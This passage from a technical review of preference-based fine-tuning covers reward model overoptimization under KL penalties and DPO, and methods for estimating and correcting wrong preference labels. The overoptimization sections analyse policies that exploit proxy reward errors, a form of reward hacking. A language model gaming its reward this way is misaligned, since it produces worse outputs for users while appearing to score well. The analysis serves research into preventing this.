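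Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold reward peaked higher and further from the reference policy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The amount of data mattered more than the size of the policy. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, whereas training four times on the same ones didn't. The hypothetical team's 2,000 double-labelled pairs would be right at that threshold on their own, while its 50,000 single labels are well above it.

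Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the true reward and to reach the point where further optimization lowered it. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

Two papers revisit these curves, but neither settles whether they hold for newer models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes the rise and fall as established and studies how the best distance depends on the number of comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) plots gold reward against recorded KL values for several sizes of policy and reward model, but describes this as "not a fitted KL scaling law". Some of the recorded KL values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

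### The penalty as early stopping

The OpenAI researchers set β to zero in all but one of their reinforcement learning experiments. In that one, they varied β and found that gold reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. With a larger β, training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold reward there was the same as when a run with a smaller β passed through that divergence. They compare the effect to early stopping.

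Early stopping is useful because it can end training before gold reward falls. But if the KL penalty does no more than stop training early, β affects gold reward only by changing how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This is expected, because the policy that maximizes the penalized objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence. But the extra proxy reward brought no measurable increase in gold reward. Under the reliability rule, each extra unit of proxy reward should add ρ units of gold reward, so this result counts against the rule's assumptions.

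The result comes from one experiment, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and the researchers warn that it "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which slows the drift from the reference policy even when β is zero. The experiment therefore compared PPO's limit alone with PPO's limit plus the KL penalty. The researchers couldn't explain why PPO's limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty.

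### Direct methods

DPO overoptimizes too, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method whose loss reaches zero once the gap in implicit reward is at least 1. The researchers tried seven values of β on Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models to summarize Reddit posts and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

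For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With the weakest KL penalties, models did best after about 25% of a single pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference policy and deteriorated almost immediately. At the same β, models trained with IPO stayed closer to the reference policy than those trained with the other two losses, as IPO's finite target margin would suggest. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

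The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which has the same form as the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore don't show how steeply quality falls beyond the peak.

The usual training statistics were also poor guides to which models were good. Under DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better a guide. A developer who chooses the β whose model best predicts the labels could easily choose a bad model.

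Accuracy is also an incomplete guide for separate reward models. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate model that spreads their scores further apart can raise gold reward faster. Two equally reliable proxies can therefore produce different gold rewards after the same amount of training.

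Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in log(π/π_ref) response length explained. Length explained more in smaller models and in models that stayed closer to the reference policy. They suggest that a model with limited freedom to change relies on the simplest features of the data. A large β may therefore reduce the total change while increasing the share due to length bias.

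They attribute overoptimization in direct methods to labels that constrain the trained model too little. Suppose two people label the same pair and disagree, as happened with 540 of the team's pairs, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. The DPO loss for that pair is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probabilities. So the loss is the same whether the model gives each response 50%, or gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on a third response that nobody has judged.

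Changing β does not affect this tie, because β multiplies a margin of zero. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty applies to the policy's own outputs, so a jump to the third response would lower the objective unless the proxy rewarded it. DPO's loss covers only the responses in the dataset. In a test with a very small model and a single labelled pair, all three losses moved probability to sequences outside the data.

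### What kind of error makes gold reward fall

A short calculation shows why independent, normally distributed errors can't cause the fall. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Multiplying each probability by exp(proxy/β) moves the mean of that distribution up by s²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is then s²/(2β²), which gives

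gain in proxy reward = s · √(2 · KL)

gain in gold reward = ρ · s · √(2 · KL)

With s = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the gain in gold reward is 0.5 at β = 1, 2 at β = 0.25 and 5 at β = 0.1, and it keeps rising as β falls. Assuming normally distributed rewards also explains the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues couldn't derive from the Bayesian interpretation alone.

In the fitted curves, this is a straight line in d with b = 0, and lower reliability only reduces a. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* interprets the two numbers in much the same way, with independent noise lowering a and b mostly reflecting the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

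Unreliable labels can therefore matter in a second way. If noise lowered a from 1 to 0.8 and left b at 0.4, the peak for reinforcement learning would move from 20 nats to 7.4. A developer would then want a smaller distance even if the base coefficient β₀ were zero, but the rule β₀/ρ would still give a coefficient of zero. The OpenAI study didn't vary label noise, so the assumption that noise leaves b unchanged is a guess.

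Heavy-tailed errors are one possible cause of overoptimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. It proves that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

A policy can raise its average proxy reward by about 10 or more by increasing the total probability of responses with a proxy reward above x from q, their probability under the reference policy, to p = 10/x. The KL divergence is then roughly p · log(p/q). If q is 1/x³, this is 0.16 nats at x = 1,000 and 0.0025 nats at x = 100,000, so the same gain requires less divergence as the responses get rarer. If q is e^(−x), the divergence stays close to 10 nats. A policy that exploits a heavy tail is almost identical to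 the reference policy, so its average gold reward is hardly any better when gold reward has light tails.

The paper also proves that the average gold reward of the best penalized policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that gold reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and that gold reward has no upper limit. The normal case above is one example.

The researchers tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme rewards found none that a policy could exploit without a large KL divergence. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average reward and require 13 nats of divergence. The researchers couldn't search every text, and light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed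 errors. Still, heavy tails don't look like the main cause of overoptimization in models like these.

They think the fall in the OpenAI experiments came from dependence between error and quality, where the features a proxy overrates also make responses worse. In the three-response example, the reply with dead links, which has a gold reward of −1, illustrates this dependence.

Even when errors average zero at every level of quality, selecting for higher proxy reward can lower the average gold reward. In an example from the paper, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest, the ordinary responses, it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses with a proxy reward above 1 have an average gold reward of 0.74. Those above 3 average only 0.34, because nearly all of them are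 ordinary responses with lucky errors. The paper says that the average approaches 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, the top of the ordinary range, so the average still doesn't grow without limit.

With a KL penalty, the same proxy errors mostly cause the gold reward to stop improving. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average gold reward only from 0.46 to 0.49. An overall reliability figure would not show this, because the proxy's accuracy varies with the quality of the response.

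### A stronger penalty where data are thin

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak when the labels cover few of the responses a trained policy might give. A reward model learned from the reference policy's responses is accurate on average for those responses. How well that accuracy carries over to another policy π depends on a coverage coefficient:

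C = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The average is over π's own responses, and C is 1 when the two policies are identical. The typical error in the reward can be up to about √C times as large under π as under the reference policy.

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can stay small even when some ratios are very large. The earlier policy, which gives a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. But its C is about 101, so the reward error could be ten times as large as under the reference policy.

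Huang and colleagues therefore penalize the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2. This penalty also protects against many heavy-tailed errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's gain in average proxy reward can't exceed √(C − 1) times the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. If that standard deviation is finite, a policy with a tiny chi-squared divergence can't achieve a huge gain.

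Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log z in the loss with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref, and caps the resulting reward gaps. The log z term keeps a KL penalty in the objective for technical reasons. The largest possible z grows in proportion to 1/β, rather than exponentially with 1/β as under DPO. In the three-response example at β = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C become 33%, 33% and 34%, instead of 18%, 29% and 53%.

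Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has four possible answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One of them has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, and the developer knows only that one is good. The fourth answer is worthless and has the remaining probability. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the reward model can only rank the two by chance. The table shows what happens with n = 50,000 if it ranks the bad one higher.

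| β | DPO: safe answer | DPO: bad rare answer | DPO: gold reward | Chi-squared: safe answer | Chi-squared: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | under 0.01% | 0.31 | 56% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.3% | 0.50 | 96% | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 16% | 84% | 0.08 | over 99.9% | 0.50 |

DPO does well at β = 0.1 but fails badly at 0.04, while the chi-squared version is safe at both. A developer who knew the right β could use either method here. Huang and colleagues say DPO fails at every β in a more elaborate example.

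They prove that, with a suitable β, the policy from their method falls short of any comparison policy's true reward by at most a constant times

√(C* · log(|Π|/δ) / n)

Here C* is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Given enough labels, the method therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that training could produce.

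The guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the best policy for the penalized objective. It doesn't protect against errors that annotators share, because if they all like dead links, that preference is part of the "true" reward. The constant is also large. With rewards between 0 and 2 and 50,000 labels, the main factors alone allow a shortfall of about 1, half the range. The number of possible policies, which is enormous for a language model, increases it further.

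A developer who changes the penalty still has to choose β. The best value depends on C* and on the true rewards, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to select it from data. A developer who doesn't know these quantities can make β proportional to 1/√n, but the regret bound then grows with C* instead of its square root.

### Wrong labels and collapse

One recent analysis appears to show that a KL penalty makes training less tolerant of wrong labels. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, studied mathematics problems for which a program rewards responses that match an answer key. Some of the keys are wrong. Without a penalty, they calculate, the wrong answers take over when the share of wrong keys exceeds

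c · g / (c · g + h)

Here g and h are the average strengths of the training signal from correct and wrong keys, and c measures how much learning from correctly labelled problems carries over to mislabelled ones. With a KL penalty, their threshold becomes

(c · g − β · Δ) / (c · g + h)

where Δ is the log-odds of the right answer to the wrong one under the reference policy. Their analysis assumes that the model initially favours the right answer. Since training normally starts from the reference policy, Δ is positive and the penalty lowers the threshold. If c · g and h are both 1 and the right answer is initially three times as likely as the wrong one, a β of 0.1 lowers the threshold from 50% to 44.5%.

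That would be strange, because the penalty pulls the model towards a reference policy that prefers the right answer. The result seems to come from a mistake in the proof. The gradient of the penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, but the next step keeps only the reference policy's own preference. If L is the model's current log-odds of the right answer to the wrong one, the pull in this simplified model should be β · (Δ − L), where the proof has −β · Δ. The pull is then zero at the start and favours the right answer once the model drifts towards the wrong one. With this correction, the right answer stays ahead in the long run as long as the share of wrong keys is below

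(c · g + β · Δ) / (c · g + h)

In the example, the penalty now raises the threshold to 55.5%. If the reference policy preferred the wrong answer, Δ would be negative and the penalty would lower the threshold. A stronger prior helps when the prior is right, as we would expect from the Bayesian reading.

The experiments can't show which of the two formulas is correct, because Yang and colleagues kept β at 0.001. In the example, that would move the threshold by about 0.05 percentage points in either direction. They did find that training could improve the model even when many of the keys were wrong. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. When the wrong keys were mistakes the model itself had made, it averaged 38.2% after training with 10% of the keys wrong, 35.0% with 70% wrong and 21.7% with 90% wrong. When the wrong keys were strings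 the model would almost never produce, it averaged 36.2% even with 90% wrong.

Training on human comparisons can't tolerate error rates that high, because a comparison has only one wrong answer, unlike a mathematics problem, and a flip rate above 50% reverses the measured preference. The timing of the harm may apply to comparisons better than the error rates do. Accuracy on correctly labelled and mislabelled mathematics problems rose together early in training and separated only later, so here too the wrong labels did most of their harm late.

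## Estimating how often the labels are wrong

Preference labels alone usually can't show how many of them are mistakes. If annotators pick one response 70% of the time, the other 30% of labels may be mistakes, or they may come from people who prefer the other response. Labelling the same pairs twice puts an upper limit on the rate of independent mistakes. For the team whose annotators agree 73% of the time, that limit is about 0.16 if mistakes are equally likely on every pair. The true rate of independent mistakes could be anywhere from zero to that limit, which doesn't include errors that annotators share.

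The flip rate ε can't replace ρ in the rule β₀/ρ, because ε describes individual labels and ρ describes the fitted reward. But a developer who knew ε could use it during training to correct for flipped labels.

### Mistakes and close calls

Suppose a share p of people would choose y₁ over y₂ if nobody made mistakes. With a flip rate of ε, the share who record y₁ is

q = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

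Even if a developer knew the recorded preference rate q exactly, they would have one equation with two unknowns, the true preference rate and the flip rate ε. A recorded rate of 70% is consistent with a true rate of 70% if no labels are flipped, 83% if ε = 0.2, or 100% if ε = 0.3. With only one label per pair, the developer also has to estimate q by pooling similar pairs.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) removes the ambiguity by assuming, "following standard practice", that p is always 1, so all of the 30% are mistakes. This overstates the flip rate wherever people's tastes differ or the responses are nearly equal in quality. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) instead let both the true preference and the flip rate vary from pair to pair. They derive the correction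 that would undo the flips, but it depends on p and q, which they say are usually unknown.

Evenly matched pairs can reveal whether annotators flip preferences for one side more often than for the other. If annotators reverse 10% of true preferences for the left-hand response and 20% of those for the right-hand one, they will choose the left-hand response in 55% of even pairs. If the two flip rates are equal, these pairs show no sign of flips, because q is 50% whenever p is 50%. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) builds a statistical test on this effect. The test detects a difference between the two flip rates but doesn't measure how large they are.

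Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, face the same problem with chatbot users who choose between responses from two different models. If users pick model A's response 60% of the time, A may be better 60% of the time and the users fully attentive, or A may always be better and the users so inattentive that 40% of their labels are wrong. Cai and Li suggest asking experts to label "a few tens" of samples to estimate A's true win rate.

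Fifty expert labels are enough to estimate the error rate only when one model is clearly better than the other. If the true win rate is 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, while the calculation depends on a lead of only 10 points over an even split. At a true win rate of 80%, the lead grows to 30 points and the standard error is 6.

### Three labels, or some clear cases

Research on label noise in classification has shown when the data determine the error rates, assuming that each item has one true label, which every annotator tries to report. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which 70% of the labels for a certain kind of item are positive. It could be that all such items are positive and annotators get 30% of them wrong, or that 70% are positive and annotators get 10% of the positives and 23% of the negatives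 wrong. One label per item can't distinguish these cases, but two independent labels per item can, because they would agree 58% of the time in the first case and 77% in the second.

Two labels per item distinguish these two explanations, but others would still fit equally well. Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per item are necessary and sufficient to rule those out, provided that the labels carry some information about the truth. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, take a different approach and require at least 2C − 1 labels per item when there are C possible answers, which also gives three for a binary choice.

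Estimating the error rates requires three labels per item because a binary problem has three unknowns: how often the first answer is true, and the error rate for each of the two answers. Two labels per item give only two independent measurements, the share of items on which both annotators chose the first answer and the share on which both chose the second. A third label adds a third measurement. The equations still have a mirror-image solution in which annotators are usually wrong, so the developer has to assume that they are usually right. The developer also needs many items with the same error rates, because three votes on a single pair give very little information.

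Preferences often violate the assumption that each comparison has one true label. Suppose 70% of people prefer y₁ and every annotator reports their preference honestly. Two annotators will then agree 58% of the time, exactly as they would if y₁ were the right answer and each annotator were wrong 30% of the time. Collecting more labels cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The other route uses anchor points, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines as items whose true label is certain or nearly so. If everyone truly prefers y₁, the recorded preference q equals 1 − ε, which gives the flip rate ε. A developer without verified labels can look for such pairs by training a model to predict the recorded labels and selecting the pairs with the most one-sided predictions.

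Estimating the flip rate from the clearest pairs fails when no pair has a nearly certain answer, as *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) points out. Suppose the clearest pairs in a dataset have a true preference of 90% and the flip rate is 10%. The recorded preference for those pairs is then 82%, and a developer who assumes their answers are certain would conclude that 18% of labels are flipped.

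Anchor points also require very accurate predictions for a few pairs. According to *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), a poor prediction at a single point can badly distort the estimate. The best achievable error at a point shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α+d)), where n is the number of labels, d is the number of features and α measures how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for a simple average.

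A developer with only one label per item can also treat the labels of similar items as repeated labels, as Nguyen and colleagues do with nearest neighbours. This requires neighbours to have the same true label, because any difference between their true labels would look like a labelling error. Liu and colleagues cite earlier results in which an item and its two nearest neighbours shared a label more than 99% of the time when the similarity measure came from clean labels, but only around 80% of the time when it came from noisy ones.

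### What 73% agreement shows

Two people labelled 2,000 of the team's pairs and agreed on 73% of them. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each annotator independently reverses it with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate a is

a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

This rearranges to 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)², which gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of a = 0.73 gives an estimated label error rate of ε = 0.161. The agreement rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, which gives ε a standard error of 0.007 and a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.18.

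Close calls turn this estimate into an upper limit. When the true preference on a pair is p, annotators sometimes disagree without any flips, and the relation becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² · average of (2p − 1)²

The average can't be more than 1, so (1 − 2ε)² must be at least 0.46 and ε can be at most 0.161. Every row of this table produces 73% agreement:

| Flip rate | True preference on every pair | Reward gap |
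|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 1.65 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 1.96 |
| 0.10 | 92% | 2.50 |
| 0.15 | 98% | 4.15 |
| 0.161 | 100% | Infinite |

In the first row, nobody makes a mistake, and every pair is a close call on which 84% of people prefer one response and 16% prefer the other. The close calls could also be concentrated in some of the pairs. Agreement would still be 73% if people all had the same preference on 46% of the pairs and were evenly divided on the other 54%.

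A third label on each pair would not help the team tell the explanations above apart. If the order of the two responses is random, the chance that three annotators all agree is 1 − 1.5 · (1 − a), or 59.5%, under every one of them. The theorem uses the third label to separate two error rates, but random ordering makes those rates equal.

A fourth label helps show whether some pairs are harder than others. If all pairs are equally hard, annotators will split two against two on 11% of them. If 46% are clear and the rest are toss-ups, they will split evenly on 20%.

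That difference matters because the limit of 0.161 assumes the same flip rate on every pair. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and annotators always find it on 46% of the pairs but guess on the rest. They again agree 73% of the time, but 27% of their labels are wrong. As long as annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, the average flip rate can't exceed the disagreement rate, 1 − a. The team's limit is therefore 0.16 if mistakes are spread evenly and 0.27 if they may concentrate on hard pairs.

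Neither limit covers errors that annotators share. Suppose that on 10% of pairs a dead link makes the worse response look better to everyone, and that annotators otherwise make independent errors at a rate of 0.161. They agree 73% of the time, just as they would without the dead links, because they agree equally often on the affected pairs, where they mostly choose the worse response. But 23% of the labels are now wrong. Independent errors at that rate would lower agreement to 65%.

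Shared errors also undermine the three-label result. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that, for items with several different labels, three noisy labels aren't enough to identify the error rates of one of them when the other two are still correlated given its true value. Labels from two annotators who fall for the same trick are correlated in this way.

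### Estimating each annotator's reliability

When the data record who gave each label, a developer can compare annotators with each other. If two annotators have flip rates ε₁ and ε₂ and every pair has a right answer, their agreement rate a satisfies 2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂). Suppose the first two annotators agree with each other 82% of the time, and each agrees with a third 66% of the time. Solving the three equations gives flip rates of 10%, 10% and 30%.

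The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, extends this idea to many annotators who label different items. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preferences with three possible labels: the first response, the second, or a tie. Each annotator has a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, for reporting each label given each true answer. Starting from a guess at these tables, the method alternates between two steps:

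1. The expectation step calculates how probable each true answer is for every pair, given the labels and the current tables.
2. The maximization step updates each annotator's table, counting every label in proportion to those probabilities. It also updates how common each true answer is.

For example, suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time picks A, while two others who are right 70% and 60% of the time pick B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (3/7) × (2/3), or about 2.6 to 1. The expectation step therefore gives A a probability of 72%, even though most of the annotators picked B. In the maximization step, the first annotator gets credit for 0.72 of a correct answer and the other two for 0.28 each. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving, but the result may not be the best possible fit.

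Huang, Zong and colleagues say that an annotator who labelled many ambiguous pairs won't be unfairly penalized. That seems doubtful, because the confusion matrix depends on the true answer and not on how hard the pair is. A good annotator who happened to get harder pairs will look worse. A later model, GLAD, includes difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives GLAD's probability of a correct label as σ(ability × easiness), with one ability per annotator and one easiness per item.

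GLAD still assumes that every item has a right answer. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, allows for close calls by giving each response a reward. An annotator s with flip rate ε_s prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

(1 − ε_s) · σ(r₁ − r₂) + ε_s · σ(r₂ − r₁)

If a response is compared with many others, the model can learn its reward from all of those comparisons. Pairs with very large reward gaps then act as anchor points, because annotators should disagree about them only by mistake. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, criticize Crowd-BT for needing verified labels to set its starting values. In their own tests, though, Crowd-BT worked about equally well when every annotator started with the same value, for most of the values they tried.

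Shejole and colleagues propose an alternative called BoRaEM. It replaces the flip rate with the consistency κ from the Bradley–Terry model, now estimated separately for each annotator:

P(s prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(κ_s · (r₁ − r₂))

As before, higher values of κ_s mean more consistent choices, and a negative κ_s describes an adversary who tends to choose the worse response. A careless annotator in Crowd-BT gets even obvious pairs wrong at a fixed rate, while one in BoRaEM makes fewer mistakes as the gap between the two responses grows.

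Fitting κ and the rewards together is difficult because they multiply each other inside a logistic function. BoRaEM gets around this by introducing a hidden variable for each comparison, which turns the logistic function into a quadratic. Let d be the current estimate of the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, and let z = κ_s · d. The expectation step gives the comparison a weight of

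v = tanh(z/2) / (2z)

The weight is 0.25 when z is near zero, 0.19 when z is 2 and 0.10 when z is 5. In the maximization step, BoRaEM first holds the rewards fixed and updates each annotator's consistency to

κ_s = Σ d / (2 · Σ v · d²)

where the sums run over that annotator's comparisons. It then holds the consistencies fixed and finds the best rewards by solving a set of linear equations. It repeats these two updates several times before returning to the expectation step.

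Suppose an annotator judges ten pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, and picks the better response seven times. The sum of d is 7 − 3 = 4. If κ_s starts at 0.8, every weight is 0.237 and the update gives κ_s = 0.84. With the rewards held fixed, further rounds settle at 0.85, where the model predicts seven correct choices out of ten. Five correct choices would give κ_s = 0, and three would give −0.85. The software also includes a prior that pulls κ_s towards zero when an annotator has few comparisons. Here it lowers the estimate from 0.85 to 0.58.

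Comparisons can't separate consistency from the size of the reward gaps, so BoRaEM fixes the scale by convention. After each round, it shifts the rewards to average zero, rescales them to a root mean square of 1, and adjusts the consistencies to match. The results therefore show only which annotators are more consistent than others. Reversing the sign of every reward and every κ_s leaves the predictions unchanged, so the developer still has to assume that most annotators mean well.

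Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on 250,249 judgments about which of two faces was older, where the true ages were known. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.17% for Crowd-BT and 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT scored 70.0%, BoRaEM 69.6%, and plain Bradley–Terry 68.0%. The gains are small, perhaps because the creators of the face dataset had already removed annotators who failed on obvious pairs.

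BoRaEM's advantage appeared when Shejole and colleagues added bad annotators to the face data, up to 44% of the total. Some chose at random, some always favoured one side of the screen, and some deliberately gave wrong answers. BoRaEM and two similar methods performed best, followed closely by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry got much worse. But in simulations without adversaries, plain Bradley–Terry was more accurate than BoRaEM when data were scarce, because BoRaEM had to estimate an extra number for every annotator.

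The theoretical support is weaker. Shejole and colleagues prove that each maximization step ends near the best available solution, but only if all rewards lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Within that range, even a perfectly consistent annotator would prefer the best item to the worst at most 55% of the time.

A larger obstacle for language models is that BoRaEM learns a separate reward for every item. Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons, but each of the team's responses appears in only one pair, so nothing connects its reward to the rewards of responses in other pairs. A reward model that scores responses from their text could connect them, and Shejole and colleagues leave a version of this to future work.

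*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that models with a single reliability number per annotator keep that number fixed across all contexts, although someone may judge recipes well and computer code badly. All these methods also measure annotators against a consensus. If most annotators like replies with dead links, the few who check the links will look unreliable.

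### Estimating flips pair by pair

Mistakes may depend more on the pair than on the person. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip probability for each pair, using only single labels. Their method assumes that a label first follows the Bradley–Terry model and then flips with a probability that depends on the pair:

ε(x) = σ(w · h(x) + w₀)

Here h(x) is a list of six features, and w and w₀ are learned parameters. The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities under the model being trained, and of their implicit rewards. Xu and colleagues chose them because long or unusual text is harder to judge and a small difference in implicit reward suggests a close decision.

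Training starts with a round of ordinary DPO, so that the language model learns the general pattern of preferences before it memorizes individual mistakes. The method then alternates between updating the flip probabilities and updating the language model, holding the other fixed each time.

If the language model gives the recorded choice a probability of p and the label is flipped with probability ε, the probability of the recorded label is (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p). This changes with ε at a rate of 1 − 2p. A label to which the model gave 5% therefore raises the estimated flip probability for pairs with similar features, one at 95% lowers it, and one at 50% has no effect.

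The flip estimates are only as accurate as the language model's predictions of the true preferences. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges to the right values, but the proof assumes that the language model already predicts true preferences exactly. If the language model learned a shared bias during the first round, the method will treat that bias as the truth and may count correct labels as flips.

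The method is also limited because its features don't change when the two responses are swapped. It can learn that annotators make more mistakes on long responses, but not that they wrongly favour the longer of the two, since that would require a flip probability that depends on whether the longer response was better.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues reversed 10% to 40% of the labels in two datasets. They scored each pair's features with a randomly initialized model and reversed the labels of pairs that scored above 0.8. They gave the method only the length features so that it couldn't match the injected pattern exactly. Their plots show predicted flip probabilities close to the actual ones and a clear separation between reversed and untouched pairs, but Xu and colleagues don't report a numerical error.

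The first round of DPO was important. On one dataset with 20% of its labels reversed, models ranked 97% to 99% of clean test pairs correctly when training included that round, and 77% to 85% when it didn't.

These tests were easier than real data in two ways. The injected flips followed a fixed rule, while a tired annotator's mistakes are partly random. The datasets also contained few close calls. Xu and colleagues had removed pairs with similar scores from one dataset before reversing any labels, and the other has large differences between its chosen and rejected responses. The results therefore don't show whether the method can distinguish mistakes from close calls.

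### What each kind of data allows

Verified labels let the team compare annotators with the truth instead of with each other. If experts established the right answer for 400 randomly chosen pairs, the team could estimate an error rate near 0.16 to within about 4 percentage points. This estimate would be less precise than the one from 2,000 double-labelled pairs, but unlike that one, it would include errors that the annotators share, provided that the experts don't share them too.

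A small verified set can also support the Dawid–Skene method when there are too few annotators to estimate error rates from their labels alone. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two, both of them language models that classified code comments. It used 400 human labels to set the starting values, along with a prior that favoured accurate annotators.

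| Data | What a developer can estimate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | The flip rate, if some pairs have a nearly certain answer or if flips follow an assumed pattern | How much of the disagreement comes from close calls |
| Two labels per pair | An upper limit on independent flips: at 73% agreement, 0.16 if the rate is the same for every pair and 0.27 if it varies | The flip rate itself, and any shared errors |
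| Four labels per pair | Whether disagreement is concentrated on some pairs | Whether annotators are guessing on those pairs or have different preferences |
| Annotator identities, with overlapping work | Which annotators are more consistent than others | Biases that most annotators share |
| A few hundred verified labels | The overall error rate, including shared errors | Precise rates for individual annotators or kinds of pair |

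## Using an estimated error rate in training

A developer with an estimate of the flip rate ε can ignore it, build it into the loss, or use it to decide how far to trust each pair. Ignoring it does little harm to a model's ability to rank responses, but more harm to the responses it writes. Corrections for a known flip rate differ in direction, with conservative DPO moving the model less and robust DPO moving it more. Some recent methods assess pairs individually or change β during training. These methods do improve results, but better detection of wrong labels explains at most part of the improvement.

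### When flips do little harm

Im and Li studied how often a model trained on flipped labels still ranks new pairs correctly. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and SLiC and assumes a limited number of training steps instead of training to convergence. In their simplified task, every prompt has the same two one-token answers. The model's representations of the prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, according to which answer is correct.

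Suppose the clusters are far enough apart, and the flip rate satisfies

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

where N is the number of labelled pairs and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

exp( −d · γ² / (5 · (2 + γ)) )

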